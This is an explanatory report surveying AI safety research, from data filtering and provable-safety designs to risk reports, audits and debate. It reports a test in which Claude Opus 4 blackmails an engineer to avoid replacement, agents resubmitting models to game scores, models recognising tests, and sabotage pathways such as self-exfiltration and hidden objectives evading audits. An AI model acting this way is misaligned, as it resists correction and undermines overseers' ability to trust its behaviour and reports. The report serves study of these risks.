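Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Greater size improved the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects by only 36% as much as it normally does for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

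Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored most of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But an attacker would have little trouble finding the data, because most of the relevant sequences are public. The researchers conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

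Other researchers are trying to make filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, say that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard good text too. Filtering individual tokens is meant to avoid this. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, keep the dangerous material but let it update only certain parts of the model, which the developer can later remove. A single training run can then produce one version for trusted biologists and another for everyone else, whereas filtering would require training each version separately.

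Someone deciding whether to publish a filtered model's weights would still need to know how much harm a lower test score prevents. Neither experiment measured this. A drop from 44% to 34% on multiple-choice questions might mean a novice can no longer get useful help with a pathogen, or it might make no difference because he can look up the missing facts. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects their measures to biological risk. The person deciding would also need to know whether a better attack than the ones tried so far would succeed.

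### Designs meant to carry a proof

Feedback and filtering both leave the developer with a system that seems safer in tests. Some researchers want a stronger result, in the form of a mathematical proof or a numerical upper limit on the probability of harm. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to a family of designs with three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything around it.
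- The *specification* states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can inspect.

For example, suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model consists of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with probabilities for whatever is uncertain. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stays below 1 in a million per day. The verifier tries to prove that the controller's dosing rule meets this limit in every situation the world model allows, including untested ones. If it can't find a proof, the pump falls back on a simpler rule with a known record. This is supposed to lower *r* by blocking any behaviour without a proof, however the controller learned it.

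The proof's guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose the verifier establishes the limit of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the equations are wrong for this patient in some way that matters. We can then conclude only that the daily risk is below 0.001 + 0.000001, or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the world model, so further work on the proof would barely reduce it.

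The specification can also leave something out. If it ruled out only low blood sugar, a controller that never gave any insulin would satisfy it. The medicine chatbot would need a world model that predicts how people act on advice and a specification that defines good advice in mathematical terms, and nobody knows how to write either one.

Engineers can already prove some properties of small neural networks in narrow settings. In 2017, for instance, Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of networks with 300 hidden units each, designed to help drones avoid collisions. Modern chatbots are much larger, with billions of parameters. Dung and Mai explain that neural networks are hard to prove safe because they are highly non-linear models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour. Most designs that aim for guarantees therefore either avoid neural networks or train them very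 differently from usual.

A related proposal, *Scientist AI*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), keeps neural networks but avoids building an agent. One part of the system would form theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. Neither would plan or act in pursuit of goals. Deception and power-seeking are mainly worries about systems that pursue goals, so Bengio and colleagues hope that a system built only to explain would be less prone to either. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. The long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch.

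As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a general-purpose AI system with a guarantee of this kind. The case for these designs still rests on theory and on proofs about much simpler systems. If a developer claimed such a guarantee, a regulator would need to ask how well the world model had predicted real events, what the specification left out, and whether the company was running the system the proof described. A provably safe system may also perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it, a commercial problem that Dung and Mai call a *safety tax*.

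### Using several methods at once

No single technique guarantees enough safety, so developers increasingly combine several. Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show how much this could help. If a system relies on one method that fails with probability 0.01, the system fails with the same probability. If it relies instead on ten weaker methods that each fail with probability 0.1, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in 10 billion cases. But if the ten methods always fail in the same circumstances, the probability that they all fail is 0.1, the same as for one of them alone.

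They then compared seven alignment techniques, including RLHF, training from AI feedback and Scientist AI, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many ways of failing, though they do differ. The comparison was theoretical, and they call the question inherently uncertain, but the filtering experiment fits their conclusion fairly well. Filtering and circuit breaking made up for each other's weaknesses against several separate attacks, but the combined attack defeated both. A company that reports the success rate of each safeguard separately therefore leaves out the number an outsider would most want, which is how often they all fail together.

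### The automated alignment researchers

Much practical alignment work consists of proposing a training method, running it, checking the results and trying again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents could do this for ten known problems. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used the company's model Claude Opus 4.8.

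The ten targets were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) and concealing uncertainty. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. They read the literature, proposed methods, shared their results and built on each other's code. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitoring model checked their code before it ran.

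Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On each benchmark they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, would have closed 75% of the gap. They combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 34%, and if a single benchmark shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

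The agents improved the scores for all ten problems, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they beat the baseline in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

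For seven of the ten problems, 28 human researchers also contributed 30 ideas. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" because the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in noisy tests. They also concede that the human researchers may not have been the strongest in the field. Both accounts instead propose that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

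The comparison also depends a good deal on which human figure is used. On deception, Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those six.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time the agent was optimising for results on the simulated conversations that had earlier served as an independent check, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the improvement would carry over to anything else.

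A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was a winning method. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on high scores might tamper with the tests.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if no agent cheats. Much of alignment research involves vague tasks whose answers are hard to check. Agents' work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then be confident in a model that is not safe. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this, so their success doesn't count against the argument. Their paper's title limits the claim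 to "well-characterized" failures, but the version on Anthropic's blog had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Someone deciding whether to release a model that agents had trained this way would still need to know about problems that have no benchmark and abilities the study did not measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a company that trained the model further for another purpose would have to check for the gains again before release.

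## How is research that informs decisions supposed to reduce risk?

Research that informs decisions reduces harm only if it changes what somebody does. Researchers measure something about an AI system, analysts use the measurement to estimate a risk, and someone compares the estimate with a risk threshold. A person with authority then launches, restricts, delays or withdraws the system. A mistake at any step can make good work at the others useless.

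### From a measurement to an action

Suppose the company with the medicine chatbot won't launch it if more than 2 in 1,000 conversations are bad. The measuring team's figure is 4 per 1,000, twice the limit. How strong this evidence is depends on how many conversations the team ran. If the team found 4 bad conversations in 1,000, the true rate in simulated conversations could plausibly be from 1 to 10 per 1,000 (the 95% confidence interval), so the chatbot might be within the limit. If it found 40 in 10,000, the range narrows to roughly 3 to 5 per 1,000, all of it above the limit. Running more simulated conversations doesn't help, though, if real users ask different questions.

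To turn a rate into a risk, an analyst also has to know how many users will ask about medicine, how many will follow the advice and how badly it will hurt them. These are the *N* and *s* of the earlier estimate, and the company's threshold doesn't depend on either. The limit is the same for a trial with 500 doctors as for a launch to the whole public. Tegmark and colleagues note that thresholds often use a measurable indicator, such as an evaluation result, in place of the risk itself. The company then doesn't have to estimate the risk each time, but the indicator is a good substitute only while the assumptions behind it hold.

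A badly chosen indicator can also let through what the threshold was meant to stop. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using technical specifications to define which chips were covered. Reuel and colleagues cite Nvidia's A800, which complied with the rule but could still perform complex AI tasks, and was a top seller in China until the US government updated the rule a year later.

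Even a correct estimate and a sensible threshold may not lead to action. The executive might get the report after the launch, decide that a competitor's release matters more, or have no authority over the sales team that has already promised the product to a pharmacy. A later section covers whether evidence has changed real release decisions.

### Capability tests and the time horizon

One of the best-known summaries of capability tests is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

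METR collects software tasks of very different lengths and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The fit gives each model a steepness, β, which measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and a time horizon, *h*. When *t* = *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

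A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6 would succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could use it only for tasks of up to about 12 minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model can keep working, since a model might finish a "four-hour" task in ten minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It needs enough tasks that are too long for a model to find where the model's success rate crosses 50%. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, a curve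 that crosses at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that crosses at 60. The estimate then depends more on statistical assumptions, and a correction to METR's modelling in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Longer tasks would help, but a single attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled person a full working week.

A lower bound of 16 hours is enough for a decision if the threshold is 10 hours, because the model has certainly passed it. If the threshold is 40 hours, the model may or may not have passed it, so the bound is not enough to decide.

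Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "rule-out" tests, which are easier than the capability that would trigger stricter safeguards, so a model that fails them is clearly below the threshold. One threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance for ruling this out easily, so the tests could not show whether it was above or below the threshold. The company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job. These employees know the job well, but they were judging their own employer's model.

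### Trials with people

An *uplift study* measures whether people can do more with a model's help, which the model's test scores don't show. Researchers give some participants access to the model and compare them with others who don't have it. The largest such study in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

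The team recruited 153 people, each with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together represent how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

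The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The model group had higher success rates on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

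Only nine people completed the core sequence, which makes the main comparison not very informative, so Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that range, which runs from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

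The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is still some evidence against a very large effect for novices using the models available that summer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

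Language models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, while the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Someone estimating the risk from a pathogen would reach very different conclusions depending on which study they used. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, though it also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

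Trials like this are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 came out. They warn against using the result to estimate the worst case for frontier models. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by October 2026, so anyone deciding about a current model has to extrapolate from systems more than a year old.

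### Demonstrations of harmful tendencies

Some researchers test what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In one much-discussed test from 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In some runs, it threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer kept it running.

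Anthropic (2025) reports that models take extreme actions tens of percent of the time in some of these simulations. Its researchers had set up the scenarios so that the model had no ethical way to protect itself. Opus 4 nearly always described openly what it was doing, and the company saw no sign of the behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model may occasionally act badly in unusual situations, which is different from having a stable harmful goal.

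Critics doubt that such tests show even that much about a model's motives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals. By the same reasoning, a model that completes a story about a cornered employee may just be following the plot the researchers wrote.

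In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was a test. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If the model were only playing along with an obvious fiction, it might be expected to blackmail more often when it wrote that the situation was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour.

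The main difficulty in estimating the risk is that 55% is the rate within the scenario. The rate in real use also depends on how often such situations arise, which nobody has measured. If they arose once in 10 million conversations, there would be about one case of blackmail in 18 million conversations. A demonstration is more useful against a claim that a model would never do something, because a single clear case can refute it.

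### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose the medicine chatbot gives bad advice in 4 of every 1,000 real conversations, but recognises three quarters of its tests as tests and gives no bad advice in those. The team would measure a rate of 1 per 1,000, below the limit of 2, and the executive would approve the launch. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error, but would make everyone more confident in the result.

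Researchers can look for awareness of being tested in the reasoning a model writes before answering. Anthropic found clear signs of it in about 5% of the conversations that an automated auditor held with Opus 4. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

This affected the outside testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had access to an early version. According to Anthropic, Apollo often saw the model say it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it neither gave a formal assessment nor claimed that the model was misaligned. An aligned model and one that had noticed the test could both have behaved well, so good behaviour would hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

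Anthropic also repeated some of its audits after suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. This uses interpretability to check a behavioural test, though researchers can't be sure they have found every way the model represents being tested. Other companies face the same problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe capabilities and behaviours that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and list evaluations that resist evaluation awareness among the research priorities.

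### Forecasts

Forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. If a company needs a year to secure its model weights against theft, it has to start a year before it trains a model worth stealing. It can't learn when that will be from tests of its current models, so it needs a forecast.

METR's time horizons show how a forecast might inform such a decision, and how uncertain it would be. Suppose the company wants its new security in place before a model reaches a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work for one person. Going from 12 hours to 160 takes 3.7 doublings. In METR's data from January 2026, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The company would have 11 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one, so a year-long project started now would finish about a month late in the first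 case and a year early in the second. The company could reasonably start now, since finishing early would probably do less harm than finishing late.

Forecasts also affect which evidence researchers collect. Hong and colleagues report that before the laboratory trial, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The researchers assumed even higher rates when planning the trial, 18.8% and 40.4%. With rates like these, about 75 people in each group seemed enough. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the trial had little statistical power.

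### How a risk report combines the evidence

In a safety case or risk report, the author uses each kind of evidence to support particular claims, then argues from those claims to a conclusion about risk. A time horizon, a laboratory trial and a blackmail scenario measure different things, so nobody can decide about a release by combining them in one formula.

In October 2025, Anthropic published an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). *Sabotage risk* is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the level of risk as they saw it. In a later talk,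 *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

The argument starts with three general claims about Claude Opus 4. The table gives the main evidence for each and the verdict from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | Verdict of METR |
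|---|---|---|
| **It is unreliable at highly complex tasks** | Capability tests; frequent errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; similar weaknesses in earlier models | Agree |
| **It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks** | Three tests of secret sabotage; no known case of complex misbehaviour without clear traces | Mostly agree |
| **It probably has no dangerous goals that persist across conversations** | An audit with over a dozen methods and hundreds of hours of human testing; monitoring of use inside the company | Mostly agree |

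One of the sabotage tests gives the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

These claims are more reassuring about harm that would take a long, careful plan than about a single bad action, so Anthropic also examined nine specific pathways to catastrophe. For example, the model might quietly do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy its own weights to an outside computer. For each pathway, the company judged how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, monitoring, and circumstances particular to that pathway. Leaking the company's secrets to sabotage it was the hardest pathway to rule out, and also the furthest removed from a direct catastrophe.

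Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It did not give a probability, because it didn't think the pathways were well enough understood for its staff to agree on one. The conclusion covered Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. No release depended on the report, since Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which the company's policy would require such a report.

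METR agreed that the risk was low but raised three issues it considered significant. The first concerned the claim about hidden reasoning. Much of Anthropic's reassurance came from reading what the model wrote as it reasoned, but METR thought training could teach a model not to write about bad goals at all. The second was evaluation awareness, because a model that is bad at hiding complex plans could still be good at recognising tests, which may be a simple task. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. If the company's precautions were weak, even a simple attempt might succeed.

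METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had behaved much as their tests predicted. The argument is therefore harder to reuse for stronger models. Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of the assessments and safeguards it had relied on.

METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised the report, and the exchange helped speed up changes to how it trained later models.

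METR had limited means of checking what it was told. It interviewed only one employee about the answers and could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power training used. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, though it made no changes. METR had more freedom when it later assessed several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because the companies had no right to approve the report's publication. But METR says this arrangement was not designed to provide robust accountability.

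Anthropic has since written a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again concluding that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, though it found several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence can help a company decide whether to withdraw a model, but it doesn't exist yet when the company decides whether to release one.

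### Technical AI governance

Governments need technical work to choose and enforce rules for AI. Reuel and colleagues call this work *technical AI governance*, where governance means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. They argue that technical work can show where governments or others need to intervene, inform the choice between possible responses, or make those responses easier to enforce or comply with.

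They sort the tasks into six capacities. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

| Capacity | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Testing what a model can do | Informs decisions |
| **Access** | Letting outside researchers study a model without exposing private data | Informs decisions |
| **Verification** | Checking a developer's claims about its training data or the location of its chips | Both |
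| **Security** | Building chips that resist tampering and block forbidden uses | Helps enforce decisions |
| **Operationalisation** | Turning a legal requirement into a technical standard | Helps enforce decisions |
| **Ecosystem monitoring** | Predicting developments and mapping supply chains | Informs decisions |

Verification serves both purposes because a regulator might use the same tool before and after making a rule. For example, a reliable way to locate chips could show that many had reached a country the government was worried about, and so lead it to restrict exports. The government could then use the tool to catch smugglers. Assessment can also serve both purposes. Reuel and colleagues suggest that better methods for testing a model without seeing its internals would help outside auditors enforce safety requirements.

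Some of the security tasks are closer to direct safety work. For example, a model that is hard to retrain for harmful uses is safer even if no government has a rule about such retraining. Reuel and colleagues include such measures only where they support governance.

Enforcement tools affect which decisions are worth making, even though they don't measure how dangerous a system is. For instance, a government that wants developers to report very large training runs needs a way to detect unreported ones. Cloud computing companies might recognise a run from a customer's pattern of chip use, but the customer could disguise the pattern or split the job between several providers. Detecting such evasion is still an open problem, and so is doing it without exposing customers' private work. Reuel and colleagues also warn that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could let a government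 spy on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

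## Which research serves both aims, and when do the aims conflict?

Some research serves both aims, usually because it produces two kinds of result. Engineers use one kind to change a system, and executives, regulators or customers use the other to make a choice.

| | Result that goes back into the system | Result that goes to a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Which internal activity or training data lies behind a bad behaviour | What an audit found, and how likely it was to find anything |
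| **Scalable oversight** | More accurate rewards for training | A better judgement of whether a claim is true |
| **Red teaming** | Successful attacks to train or filter against | How easily attackers succeed, and how many flaws probably remain |
| **Monitoring and containment** | Limits on what the system can do | Alerts and records of what it did |
| **AI advisers** | Better ratings from people who give feedback | Arguments and forecasts about a choice |

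The two aims often support each other. But when a developer trains a system to pass a test, the test may stop being good evidence about the system.

### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Suppose the medicine chatbot's developer finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the chatbot tells a user what she wants to hear. Engineers could identify the training conversations that strengthen the pattern and remove them. An auditor could look for the same pattern in the finished model and report to the executive.

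It is hard to judge such an audit by running it on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore plant a flaw first. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective involving reward hacking and trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who didn't know the objective then searched the model, and three found it. So auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts are too few to show how often. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the search to narrow that range, because they now know the objective.

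Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor, because an agent starts afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

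With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different openings for the model under investigation to continue, and it did not look inside that model. Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one relatively easy group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

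Tools that examine a model's internal activity sometimes helped the agent. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one version of these models, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 investigations with the chat window alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that translates internal activity into recognisable topics. But it succeeded 15 times with a tool that only controlled how the model's answers began.

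These success rates are more useful to an engineer than to an executive. An engineer with a tool that finds half of all hidden behaviours can try to fix that half. The executive mostly needs to know what it means if the audit finds nothing. Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds 35.5% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers her estimate to about 14%. If it finds 58%, her estimate falls to just under 10%. A real auditor would also have no answer key showing which of ten guesses was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

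Developers are starting to use outside interpretability researchers for both purposes. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says the assessments will also complement its safety cases, so the same work might help fix a training run and provide evidence about the resulting model.

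### Debate as a training signal and as advice

Debate is one method of scalable oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game for two AI systems and a human judge:

1. Both systems see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks the system that said the most useful true things.
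5. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, and training makes both systems better at winning.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. The debate ends when one system concludes that it can't say anything more to change the judge's mind.

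The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full comparison of every destination. Two opponents choose that line, and each has a reason to find the other's weakest point, so a short debate might settle a complicated question. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether that holds in a particular setting.

They also describe a case where the judge needs only simple arithmetic. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks a quarter whose count is wrong, and so on. After about 40 steps a single number remains. The judge can catch the false total by checking that Alice's counts add up and testing whether that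 number is prime.

The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* = 1 mean that the judge accepts the argument for an answer to question *q*. A single system only has to find some argument *x* that he accepts. In a debate of *n* statements, Alice needs an opening that she can defend against every reply:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1 \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots \exists x_{n-1}\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})=1$$

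With help from one system, a judge who can check arguments quickly can handle the class of problems called NP. If perfect debaters argue for enough rounds, the judge can handle PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treat this only as an analogy because real debaters and judges make mistakes.

After training a system through debate, the developer can just ask it for an answer, since it should have learned to give answers that would hold up in a debate. But a person deciding whether to believe a particular answer might want to read the debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much research on scalable oversight produces training signals, whereas the overseer of a system in use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, an arrangement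 researchers call *consultancy*.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy in five human experiments with 507 participants in total. In the single-judge experiments, each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, saw either a debate or a consultancy session, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

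Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is encouraging, but random guessing between two statements gives 50%, and people still chose wrongly about four times in ten after reading a debate. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transferred to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test doesn't support that claim (*p* = 1.0). The best result, 65.3%, came from a weighted vote among several people.

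AI judges did not benefit as consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They asked weaker models to judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its criticisms. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

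Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

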